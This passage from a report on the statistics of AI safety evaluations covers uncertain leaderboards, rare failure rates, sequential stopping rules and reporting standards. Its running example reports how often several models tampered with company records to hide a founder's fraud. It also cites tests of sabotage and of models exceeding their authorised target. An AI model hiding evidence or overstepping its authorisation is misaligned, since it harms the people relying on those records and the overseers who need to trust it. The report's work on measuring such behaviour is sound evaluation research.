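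*The Leaderboard Lottery* examines whether the top-ranked model is really the best. Its simulations draw new sets of prompts, using data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a large public ranking. The reported winner was truly the best model in 0% to 58% of cases, depending on the task. At 95% confidence, the sets of models that could plausibly be the best contained 8 to 35 models.

The choice of analysis can also reorder a table. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), three models changed places under a different but equally defensible scoring rule. Continuously updated leaderboards have a further problem because people check them repeatedly. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) notes that most ranking methods assume a fixed amount of data. These methods don't guard against someone checking until a favourite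 model takes the lead.

### Why safety leaderboards have the most trouble near zero

As developers reduce a harmful behaviour, the models' failure rates cluster near zero, and chance variation grows relative to those rates. With 20 runs, the standard error is about a fifth of the failure rate for a model that fails half the time, but nearly as large as the failure rate for a model that fails 5% of the time.

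Twenty runs also allow few possible scores. About three quarters of models with a 5% failure rate will have either no failures or one. Differences that matter in use can disappear. If one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.1%, they will have the same count after 20 runs each about 80% of the time. The safer model will come out ahead 18% of the time, and the more dangerous one 2% of the time. False alarms by the judge make the two even harder to tell apart.

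Comparing surgeons by their patients' death rates raises the same difficulty. *Feasibility of Comparing the Results of Pancreatic Resections between Surgeons* found an average death rate of 3.1% after operations on the pancreas. With a test that wrongly flags only one surgeon in a thousand, a surgeon who does 50 of these operations a year would need a death rate more than five times the average to stand out. *Individual surgeon mortality rates* reports that when England began publishing individual surgeons' figures in 2013, some researchers warned that they could create "false complacency". A table showing several AI models with 0% failure rates could create the same complacency.

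### Ties, tiers and probabilities

The simplest improvement is to show ties. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each model's place. A model's best place in the spread is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, and its worst is the place it would hold if every model with an overlapping interval were better. Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap.

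Ties don't always divide models into neat groups. In the fraud cover-up data, the pairwise tests behind the rank intervals don't separate Gemini 3.1 Pro from Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5, but they find a clear difference between Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Tiers that separate those two must therefore also separate Gemini 3.1 Pro from at least one model it may equal. An evaluator could put the five models with three or fewer failures in a safer tier and the six with 13 or more in a less safe one, leaving Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 in neither.

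Tiers can also be based on fixed failure-rate cutoffs, which the evaluator should choose before seeing the counts. Suppose a model is "low" if its whole Wilson interval is below 25%, "high" if the whole interval is above 40%, and "unresolved" otherwise. Three of the 13 models would be low, six high and four unresolved. A model's label then doesn't depend on which other models are in the table, and more runs can resolve the unresolved ones.

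A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that each model is the safest or the least safe. The evaluator draws a failure rate for every model from its posterior distribution, notes which models have the lowest and highest rates, and repeats this thousands of times. With uniform priors, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each have a 43% probability of being the safest of the 13 models, and Opus 4.8 has 10%. DeepSeek V4 has a 73% probability of being the least safe, and Grok 4.3 has 23%.

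A model's probability of being the worst needs a baseline for comparison and a sensible prior. Before any runs, each of ten models has a 10% probability of being the worst. After its three failures, model J's probability is 41% with uniform priors, although its true failure rate is no higher than the others'. Pooling lowers this to roughly 30%. The pooled failure rates are more informative here. They are 6.5% for J and 4.2% for the models with no failures, so even if J were the worst, it would probably not be the worst by much.

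## How should a limited number of trials be spent?

Lynch and colleagues ran 260 fraud cover-up trials in one scenario, 20 for each of 13 models. An evaluator who wants failure rates that generalise beyond that scenario would need more scenarios, even if that meant fewer runs in each. An evaluator who only wants to separate safe models from dangerous ones could have stopped testing DeepSeek V4 much earlier, since it failed all 20 trials.

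### Choosing between scenarios and repeats

Suppose each new scenario costs *c*_s to write and check, and each run costs *c*_r. With *M* scenarios and *N* runs in each, the total cost is *M*(*c*_s + *Nc*_r). The variance of the estimated generalised rate is (τ² + *w*/*N*)/*M*, where τ² is the variance between scenarios and *w* is the average variance of a single run within a scenario. If the evaluator spends a fixed budget *B*, the variance becomes

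(τ² + *w*/*N*) · (*c*_s + *Nc*_r)/*B*

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on *N*. The term τ²*c*_r*N* grows with more repeats and the term *wc*_s/*N* shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the best number of runs per scenario:

*N* = √((*w*/τ²) · (*c*_s/*c*_r))

In the earlier example, where a model fails 10% of the time in half of all scenarios and 50% in the other half, τ² is 0.04 and *w* is 0.17. If a scenario costs $50 and a run costs $1, the best number of runs per scenario is √(4.25 × 50), or about 15. The table shows what a budget of $1,000 buys.

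| Runs per scenario | Scenarios | Total trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 | 10.5 points |
| 5 | 18 | 90 | 6.4 points |
| 15 | 15 | 225 | 5.8 points |
| 30 | 12 | 360 | 6.2 points |
| 100 | 6 | 600 | 8.3 points |

Any number of runs from 5 to 30 gives a standard error within 10% of the lowest achievable, so rough guesses at the variances and costs are good enough. With more realistic audits at $25 per run, the best number of runs falls to 3.

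Testing several models changes the best number of runs per model in each scenario, because the models can share scenarios. If 13 models are tested on every scenario, adding one run for every model costs $13 in total, instead of $1 for a single model, while the scenario still costs $50. The best number is then about 4.

Comparing two models on the same scenarios requires more repeats per scenario than estimating one model's failure rate, because much of the difference between scenarios cancels out. The evaluator replaces τ² with the variance, across scenarios, of the gap between the models' failure rates, and *w* with the sum of their within-scenario variances. If the second model fails 10 percentage points more often on average and the gap has a standard deviation of 15 points, about 20 runs per model in each scenario is best.

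Repeats can be worth much less than in these examples. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times each with two different prompts. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. For the median model, even unlimited repeats would narrow the interval for new problems by only 14%, compared with 56% in the example above. Repeating a problem was worthwhile only if a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. The models were run with little randomness in word choice, and more randomness would make repeats more valuable.

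### What a single run per scenario hides

If new scenarios take no effort to obtain, running each one once gives the most precise average. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for prompts and responses. With Petri's library of more than 170 scenarios, new ones take almost no effort to obtain until the evaluator has used them all. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) suggests varying the wording of the prompt after that. Its plan puts new questions first because differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a large test of general knowledge.

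However, a single run per scenario can't distinguish a model that always fails in 30 scenarios out of 100 from one that fails 30% of the time in all 100, because both would fail about 30 times. The first model's developer should look for what those 30 scenarios have in common, but the second model could fail in any of the 100 scenarios.

With one run per scenario, an evaluator also can't tell how precise the fixed-scenario rate is. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs of each task would have the same result, one run per task gives the exact score, but the evaluator can't know that it is exact.

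Their solution is to run every task once and a random quarter of them, 220, a second time. If the two runs disagree on few of those 220 tasks, the unobserved runs probably wouldn't change the score much, and the interval can be narrower. They tested this on recorded results from 16 model configurations. For 15 of the 16, the intervals were narrower on average than when the same total of 1,100 runs was drawn at random from all tasks. The median reduction was 31%. The evaluator has to choose the repeated tasks before seeing any results.

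### Sending the next run where it helps most

The designs described so far fix the number of runs in advance. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead choose each run based on the results of earlier ones. They model each prompt's success rate with its own beta distribution and estimate how many prompts have a rate above some threshold. An evaluator interested in failures might estimate how many scenarios have a failure rate above 20%.

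Let γ be the current probability that a scenario's failure rate is above the limit. The uncertainty about that scenario is γ(1 − γ), which is largest when γ is one half. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Calculate γ(1 − γ) for every scenario.
2. Work out what it would become after one more failure and after one more clean run, and average the two using their predicted probabilities.
3. Run the scenario with the largest expected drop.
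4. Update that scenario's beta distribution.

For example, suppose one scenario has had no failures in 5 runs and another has had 2 in 5. With uniform priors, the probability γ that the failure rate is above 20% is 26% for the first scenario and 90% for the second. Another run would reduce γ(1 − γ) by 0.016 on average in the first scenario and by 0.003 in the second, so the next run goes to the first. If the first scenario reached 20 runs with no failures, another run would reduce γ(1 − γ) by less than 0.0001 on average.

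This version is called greedy. A variant called Thompson sampling explores more by using a random draw from each beta distribution in step 2 instead of its average. Kher and colleagues compared both with a round-robin, which runs every prompt equally often. On two agent benchmarks, one with 15 simulated household tasks and one with 27 web-search questions, greedy needed 43–44% fewer runs than the round-robin to reach the same accuracy. On MT-Bench, where a judge compared two models' answers to 80 prompts, it needed less than half as many. Thompson sampling did slightly worse than greedy.

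On JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful requests, there was almost no gain at a threshold of 95%. The tested model refused most of the requests more than 95% of the time, and confirming such a high rate takes many runs for every request. With a threshold of 80% or lower, a few refusals were enough to settle most requests, and the greedy version saved 54–84% of the runs.

Safety evaluators will often be in the same position, because most scenarios have failure rates near zero. Showing with 95% confidence that a scenario's failure rate is below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, regardless of how the trials are ordered. Showing that it is below 20% takes only 14, and the rest of the budget can go to the few scenarios that have produced failures. Adaptive allocation is therefore much better at finding a few bad scenarios than at showing that every scenario has a low failure rate.

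Simpler adaptive rules can allocate too few trials to scenarios with low failure rates. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes a few runs per question, followed by extra runs in proportion to each question's estimated standard deviation. A scenario with no failures in its first runs has an estimated standard deviation of zero, so it gets no more. With five initial runs, a scenario with a 10% failure rate would have a 59% chance of being dropped this way. The beta distributions avoid this because they still assign some probability to future failures in a scenario that has had none.

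Adaptive allocation also makes the overall share of failed trials misleading, since uncertain scenarios get more runs. The evaluator should estimate each scenario's failure rate separately, then average the rates with equal weight. To compare two models, Kher and colleagues choose the prompt that would be most informative about both models combined, then run both on it. In a simulation with half as many runs per model as prompts, this method picked the better model 84% of the time, compared with 73% for the round-robin.

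### Why checking until the result looks good breaks ordinary intervals

Suppose a developer will release a model once the one-sided 95% upper limit on its failure rate is below 14%, and checks after every run. The developer can stop after 20 runs with no failures, 32 runs with one, or 43 runs with two. If the true failure rate is exactly 14%, the chance of 20 clean runs is 4.9%, within the 5% that the limit allows. But the chance of stopping by the 32nd run is 7.5%, and by the 43rd it is 9.2%. The chance grows because a model with an early failure can still pass later, and testing ends once it passes, so further failures can't reverse the decision.

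Checking the results even a few times as they come in can greatly increase the chance of a false positive. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated 200 tosses of a fair coin and tested for bias after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. Each test had a nominal error rate of 5%, but at least one of the five wrongly found a bias in 16.5% of the simulations. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who kept checking forever would be certain to find a bias eventually.

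### A stopping rule that allows constant checking

A sequential test can control its error rate no matter how often the evaluator checks the results. The simplest kind multiplies likelihood ratios. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model's failure rate is below 20%, and hopes it is about 5%. The running product starts at 1. Each clean run multiplies it by 0.95/0.80, or 1.19, and each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. If the product reaches 20, the evaluator stops and concludes that the failure rate is below 20%.

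The total behaves like the money of a gambler who bets against the claim that the rate is 20% or more. If the claim is true, the bets are at best fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money. The chance of wrongly rejecting the claim is therefore at most 5%, even if the evaluator checks after every run. A second total with the inverse factors tests whether the rate is above 5%.

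| Failures so far | Conclude "below 20%" once there have been | Conclude "above 5%" if there have been at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 runs | not possible |
| 1 | 27 runs | not possible |
| 2 | 36 runs | not possible |
| 3 | 45 runs | 9 runs |
| 4 | 54 runs | 18 runs |
| 5 | 63 runs | 27 runs |

Checking the results after every run adds few runs here. A model with no failures needs 18 runs, compared with 14 in a test with a fixed number of runs. In the fraud cover-up data, testing would have stopped after 18 runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and after 3 for DeepSeek V4. The six models with 13 or more failures would have needed at most 41 runs in total instead of 120, whatever order their failures came in. Models with a failure rate near 11% take the longest, so the evaluator should set a maximum number of runs and call any model that reaches it without a result unresolved.

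The rule supports a conclusion about a threshold, but the share of failures when testing stops is a poor estimate of the failure rate. If testing stops because a model fails three times in its first nine runs, the observed rate is at least 33%, even if the true rate is 10%.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues use products of this kind when an auditor also chooses each test case in light of earlier results. These cases can show that at least one sizeable group of cases falls below a required standard, but they can't show a system's average performance, because the auditor is looking for failures. In simulations, an auditor that already knew the weak group could show such a weakness after 15 to 25 cases. Auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a real weakness, so how informative a pass is depends on how good the auditor is at finding failures.

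### Intervals that stay valid

A confidence sequence gives an interval after every run. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) defines it as a sequence of intervals for which, with the stated probability, every one contains the true value. The evaluator can therefore stop at any point and report the latest interval.

The test in *Bayes with No Shame* leads to a simple version. With a uniform prior, the 95% interval after *k* failures in *n* runs contains every rate *p* for which

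C(*n*, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) > 1/(20(*n* + 1))

After 20 runs, this interval includes every failure rate that gives the observed number of failures a probability above 1 in 420. For a model with no failures, its upper limit is 26%, compared with 17% for the Clopper–Pearson interval. For Claude Opus 4.6, which failed 8 of its 20 runs, it runs from 13% to 72%, compared with 22% to 61% for the Wilson interval.

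That is a large penalty if the evaluator only needs to check the results once or twice. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that tests designed for a fixed schedule of checks can detect more than tests that allow checking at any time. With two planned checks, an evaluator can use a one-sided 97.5% limit at each, which raises the limit for 20 clean runs from 13.9% to 16.8%.

### What Bayesian updating guarantees

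A Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on why the evaluator stopped. Three failures in 20 runs turn a uniform prior into Beta(4, 18), whether the evaluator planned 20 runs or stopped because the result looked good. Some statisticians have concluded that optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians.

*Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (De Heide and Grünwald, 2017) examines a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder that seemed to support this. The simulation ran 40,000 experiments, stopping each when the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis or after 25 observations. The odds stayed accurate. When an experiment ended with odds of about 10 to 1 for a hypothesis, that hypothesis was true about ten times as often as the other.

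But the simulation drew the true effects from the same prior that the analysis used. De Heide and Grünwald accept the result under that condition but show that it can fail to hold at particular values of the true effect. This matters because most analysts choose priors for convenience. A uniform prior on the failure rate, for example, implies that half of all models fail more than half the time, which few evaluators believe.

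Suppose a developer starts with a uniform prior and releases a model once the probability that its failure rate is below 14% reaches 95%. If the true rate is exactly 14%, there is a 10% chance that the developer releases the model by the 42nd run. Across many models whose rates follow the uniform prior, at most 5% of the released models have rates above 14%. An evaluator who needs a guarantee for each possible rate should use a sequential test, or simulate the whole procedure at several true rates before starting.

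### A few runs for every model, then more for some

When there are many models, an evaluator can use a small first round to decide which ones to test further. With 260 trials and 13 models, for example, the first round might give each model 5 trials, and only models with at most one failure would continue. A model with a 5% failure rate would continue 98% of the time, and one with a 50% failure rate would continue 19% of the time.

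If the observed shares in the fraud cover-up data were the true rates, about six models would continue on average. The remaining 195 trials would give each of them about 32 new runs. A model with no failures in those runs would have a one-sided upper limit of 8.9% on its failure rate, compared with 13.9% after 20 runs with no failures, for the same total number of trials. The evaluator would learn less about the models that dropped out, which is acceptable if the aim is to find the safest ones.

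The winner's curse applies here too. A model with a true failure rate of 20% that passes the first round has an average observed rate of 11% in that round. If the evaluator excludes the first-round runs, the final estimate averages 20%, but it uses only 32 of the model's 37 runs. Including them lowers the average estimate to about 19%, so the bias is small in this design, but it grows if the first round is larger or the selection is stricter.

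The evaluator can also keep the early runs and use a Bayesian analysis that includes the first-round counts of all 13 models. The selection then depends only on data already in the analysis, so the posterior needs no separate correction, though it still depends on the prior.

A first round with several scenarios can also provide the variances needed for the allocation formula. In Zhou, Wen and colleagues' data, two or three runs on half of the problems predicted the intraclass correlation in the other half with an average error of about 0.1. Using all five runs reduced the error only to 0.08.

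### Reusing earlier models' results

An evaluator who has already tested many models on the same scenarios can try to predict how a new one will do. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, fit a statistical model to earlier models' answers and use it to predict the new model's chance of success on each question. They then test the new model on some of the questions and correct the predictions. If the evaluator picks those questions at random, the estimate is

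average prediction over all questions + average of (actual result − prediction) over tested questions

This is the same idea as prediction-powered inference, with earlier models in place of the judge. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

Hsu and Shekhar built confidence sequences on these predictions and tested them on simulated benchmarks. The intervals narrowed more slowly when the new model differed from the earlier ones. No rule for choosing the next question was always best, and choosing at random was often competitive.

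Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026), in *BayesAME*, are more optimistic about choosing which questions to ask. Their method groups questions on which earlier models had identical results, and assumes that a new model will do similarly on groups with similar records. It keeps adding questions until the estimate is stable and its 95% credible interval is narrow enough. In one demanding test, the method had to estimate the full benchmark scores of the ten best models after learning only from much weaker ones. Its estimates were still usually more accurate than the average over randomly chosen questions.

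*BayesAME* does best with many earlier models or with detailed scores, which make almost every question's record unique. This helps reconcile the two results. When many questions share the same record, the method goes back to choosing at random. A dozen earlier models that rarely fail would leave most safety scenarios with the same record of no failures, giving the method little basis for choosing among them.

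These methods also treat each question's result as fixed, so they don't help in deciding how many times to repeat a long interaction whose outcome varies. And a new model may fail where its predecessors did not, which is often what a safety evaluation is meant to discover. Earlier results are safer to use for planning, such as estimating τ² and *w* or finding scenarios that separate models well. A planning mistake wastes some runs, but it doesn't make a dangerous model look safe.

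## What should a report of failure rates contain?

Readers can judge a failure rate only from what the evaluator publishes. A line such as "Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0%" omits the number of runs, the scenario, the judge and the range of failure rates consistent with the data.

### How many papers report uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced tests for language models. Only 16.0% of them, about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The articles came from 46,114 published at six major conferences between 2018 and 2024. Keyword filtering and an AI model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts then selected and read the final set.

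In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo cites the 16% as the share of papers that ran statistical tests. The true share may be lower, because the 16% also includes papers that only gave uncertainty estimates. The figure is also approximate, because when two reviewers read the same 46 articles, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 across all the review's questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Only 8.1% of the reviewed articles were about alignment, so the review is weak evidence about how safety evaluators report their results today.

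The review also found that only 17.1% of the articles used any randomly chosen test items, while 27.0% relied at least partly on items that were easy to obtain. An interval for the generalised rate assumes a random sample, so it would have been hard to justify in many of these articles.

### Petri 2.0: 1,086 scores from 181 scenarios

Anthropic's January 2026 results for Petri 2.0 include more detail than most. The captions list 181 scenarios, 362 conversations and 1,086 scores for each tested model, and label the error bars as 95% confidence intervals. However, Anthropic doesn't state in the post how it computed the intervals, which matters because the 1,086 scores are not independent.

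Each scenario produced two conversations with three verdicts each, and extra verdicts on one conversation can't show what the tested model would do in another. Suppose the judges gave yes-or-no verdicts and recorded a failure rate of 10%. If all 1,086 verdicts were independent, the standard error would be 0.9 percentage points. If the six verdicts on each scenario always agreed, there would be only 181 independent observations, and the standard error would be 2.2 points. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, it would be 1.7 points. Readers can't tell which of these assumptions the published error bars are based on.

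Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on how many scenarios give a model a chance to misbehave. Petri 2.0 added 70 scenarios to the original 111. If a model misbehaved in 20 of the original scenarios and none of the new ones, its rate would fall from 18% to 11% without any change in the model.

A report should state in how many runs the model found the material it could misuse, because a failure rate can also fall when the model overlooks that material. When Anthropic made its scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Researchers who read the transcripts found that some models had missed or ignored the material, which now appeared later and among more routine content.

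### Bloom: three suites of 100 trials

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) released a tool that writes scenarios for a chosen behaviour, runs them and scores each transcript from 1 to 10. Its main measure is the share of trials that score at least 7. The paper tested 16 models for four behaviours, with three suites of 100 trials for each pairing of model and behaviour. Its error bars show the standard deviation across the three suites.

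That standard deviation describes how much the failure rate varies from one suite to another. Readers may mistake it for a 95% confidence interval for the average, which would be much wider. If the three suites have failure rates of 10%, 14% and 18%, a bar of one standard deviation either side of the average runs from 10% to 18%. A 95% interval that treats the three rates as draws from a normal distribution runs from 4% to 24%. Under the same assumption, one-standard-deviation bars contain the true average only 77% of the time.

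The bar also disappears when all three suites have no failures. Even if the 300 trials were independent, the upper end of the Wilson interval would be 1.3%.

Bloom can write new scenarios for each suite, so the bars reflect some of the differences between scenarios, but not the effect of anything that stays the same in all three suites. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios, played the user and judged the transcripts in every suite, and another model might have produced different rates. In a separate experiment, Gupta and colleagues instructed a model to become increasingly peppy during a conversation. The instructed model scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary version when GPT-5 ran the conversations, but about 6 points higher when the other models they tried ran them.

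The researchers also checked the judge against their own labels for 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with these labels, the highest of the judges they tested. The correlation is useful evidence that the judge ranks transcripts sensibly, but correcting a failure rate requires its sensitivity and specificity at the cutoff of 7.

### Figures in announcements and system cards

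AI developers also publish failure rates in launch announcements and in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%.

A gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance even with 20 trials per model. Readers need to know the number of trials to judge how low GPT-6 Astra's rate is. With no failures, the upper end of the Wilson interval is 16% after 20 trials, 3.7% after 100 and 0.4% after 1,000. Readers also need to know whether both models ran with the same safeguards and how many different tasks the test contained.

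Verbal summaries can be even harder to interpret than percentages. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 summarises the result of an automated behavioural audit as a "slight regression" on overall misaligned behaviour. A slight difference may be well established or well within the range of chance, so such a summary should include the size of the difference and its interval.

A report should also state the number of scenarios. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of notes on Anthropic's method, describes 2,300 sessions per model, two for each of about 1,150 scenarios, with scores on roughly 30 dimensions. A report that highlights a difference on one dimension should state how many dimensions the evaluators compared.

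OpenAI's (2026) system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a dated list of changes. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected results on a health test after finding a misconfiguration and added results from updated versions of some alignment tests. Such a list lets readers check which version of a test produced a quoted figure.

### Labelling error bars

An error bar needs a label because the same data can produce very different bars. For Claude Opus 4.6, which failed 8 of 20 runs, a bar of one standard error runs from 29% to 51%. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 22% to 61%. If the intervals for all 13 models have to hold at once, a Bonferroni-corrected interval runs from 13% to 73%.

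Arawjo found that developers often don't explain what their error bars or margins of error represent. Scale AI, for example, gave a plus-or-minus figure without explaining it. Anthropic labelled some results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Readers can infer from this label that the bars leave out the variation between problems, but not whether they show standard errors or confidence intervals. The only report he found that plotted 95% confidence intervals came from METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete.

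He recommends 95% confidence intervals because readers tend to assume that an error bar contains nearly all plausible values, but a bar extending one standard error each way gives only about 68% confidence. Extending the bar to two standard errors each way gives roughly a 95% interval only in large tests.

Arawjo also suggests bars that are solid over the 95% interval and fade out towards the 99.9% interval, so that readers don't treat the end of a bar as a sharp boundary. This is a good idea, but a plain bar with a full caption is enough. For the fraud cover-up data, the caption could be "95% Wilson intervals for each model's failure rate in this scenario, from 20 runs per model. The intervals don't account for judge errors."

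### What to include

A report should begin with an exact definition of the behaviour. One of Bloom's four tests, "instructed long-horizon sabotage", measures whether a model can and will carry out a harmful side task in secret when the evaluator tells it to. A chart labelled only "sabotage" would suggest that models did this unprompted. If failures differ in severity, the report should count them separately, as Lynch and colleagues did with covert and disclosed interventions.

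Alongside the raw counts, a report should state which trials the denominator includes. When Lynch and colleagues gave judges a stricter definition of compliance, Claude Mythos Preview returned the wrong label in 6 of 90 calls and gave no valid label in 75.6% of them. Its rate of wrong labels was 6.7% across all calls, or 27% across the 22 calls that produced a valid label.

Invalid runs can also hide failures. With a limit of 10,000 tokens per call, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes ran out of tokens before giving a label, and its measured error rate was 50.0%. Raising the limit to 32,000 tokens nearly eliminated these cases and increased the measured rate to 74.4%. For each model, the report should therefore give the number of runs started, the number excluded and the reasons for exclusion.

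A report that gives only the number of trials can also make the evidence for the generalised rate look stronger than it is, because many of the trials may be variations of the same few scenarios. For example, when Bloom's diversity setting is 0.2, a suite of 50 trials contains ten distinct scenarios with four variations of each.

The report should give the exact model versions, instructions and settings for the auditor, the judge and the tested models. In the Petri 2.0 tests, for example, Anthropic switched off extended reasoning for its own and OpenAI's models to bring out more varied behaviour, so the results may not apply to those models with reasoning switched on.

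Most of the remaining items concern choices that affect how readers should interpret the numbers. The table shows how a report on the fraud cover-up data could present them.

| Item | Entry for the fraud cover-up data |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model creates or changes a lasting company record in a way that could hide legal evidence against the founder. The first investor notice and ordinary cover emails don't count. |
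| Scenarios and repeats | One scenario, 20 runs for each of 13 models |
| Auditor and judge | The same Petri auditor for every model, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Give exact versions, instructions and settings. |
| How the evaluators found the scenario | They searched for failures and revised the scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. |
| Rate being estimated | The fixed-scenario rate with this auditor and judge |
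| Intervals | Two-sided 95% Wilson intervals for each model separately, without judge errors |
| Comparisons | 78 possible pairs of models. List any other behaviours and scenarios tested, including those with no findings. |
| Excluded runs | Give the number for each model, with reasons. |

### A report on five models

A report that includes this information can present each model's results briefly. The pooled estimates below come from the beta distribution fitted to all 13 models, so they assume that the models form one group.

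| Model | Failures | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval | Pooled estimate | Wording the data support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% | 98% | "It tampered with records in every run, and its rate in this scenario is probably very high." |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 of 20 | 65% | 43% to 82% | 64% | "By its own verdicts as judge, it tampered in 13 of 20 runs. This doesn't settle whether it does so more than half the time." |
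| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 of 20 | 40% | 22% to 61% | 40% | "It tampered repeatedly in this scenario, but its rate is uncertain." |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 20 | 5% | 1% to 24% | 6.5% | "The judge recorded one case, which someone should confirm by reading the transcript." |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% | 1.7% | "The judge recorded no cases in 20 runs, so the rate in this scenario may be as high as about 16%." |

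The wording for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is very different from "Claude Sonnet 4.6 does not tamper with records", which would mean that the failure rate is zero in every scenario and with every auditor, and that the judge missed no tampering. Twenty runs of one scenario can't establish any of this. In 1,000 sessions like the one tested, a rate of 16% would mean 160 cases of tampering, and even the pooled estimate of 1.7% would mean 17.

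Writing that the model "tampers with records up to 16% of the time" would be just as misleading, because 16% is the upper limit for any model with 20 clean runs, including one that never fails. A developer who thinks this limit makes a model look worse than it is can run more trials. Another 40 standard audits would cost $33 to $61, and if they were all clean, the limit would fall to 6%.

### What official guidance asks for

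In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated tests of language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers setting objectives, running tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

NIST's draft best practices recommend giving confidence intervals or standard errors and not generalising beyond what a test was meant to measure (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). For tests with few failures, a report should use confidence intervals rather than standard errors, because the usual standard error is zero for a model with no failures.

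Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes more of the draft's contents. NIST distinguishes variation between a model's repeated answers from variation between test items, and suggests publishing results for individual items as well as averages. It also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers ask NIST to also recommend that evaluators report how much results vary between runs of the same task and how severe the failures are. Both additions would help readers of failure rates, because an average can combine harmless mistakes with rare but disastrous ones.

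NIST's later publication on statistical models, AI 800-3, addresses the choice between the fixed-scenario and generalised rates. In its summary, NIST recommends that evaluators specify which kind of accuracy they are measuring, choose a method that suits it and disclose their assumptions.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, issued *Best Practice* (2026) in July. It asks evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. If they revise a test repeatedly, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. For a scenario designed to produce failures, this record would show readers which models the evaluators tested while revising the scenario and how far each revision raised the failure rate.

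However, the network's guidance leaves out the interpretation of results, tests of AI agents, and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Simulated tests for record tampering are both agent tests and propensity evaluations. NIST's draft also focuses on capabilities, although it says many of its practices apply to other properties.

Evaluators need to make some changes to guidance for capability tests before using it for failure rates. When they want to know the most a model can do, they have good reason to keep adjusting the prompt until it performs well. But adjusting a scenario until a model fails shows only that the failure is possible, so a report should not present the resulting rate as typical.

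Publishing the transcripts lets readers check much of this. Lynch and colleagues published all 260 fraud cover-up transcripts, so anyone who doubts GPT-5.5's verdicts or prefers another definition of tampering can recount the failures.
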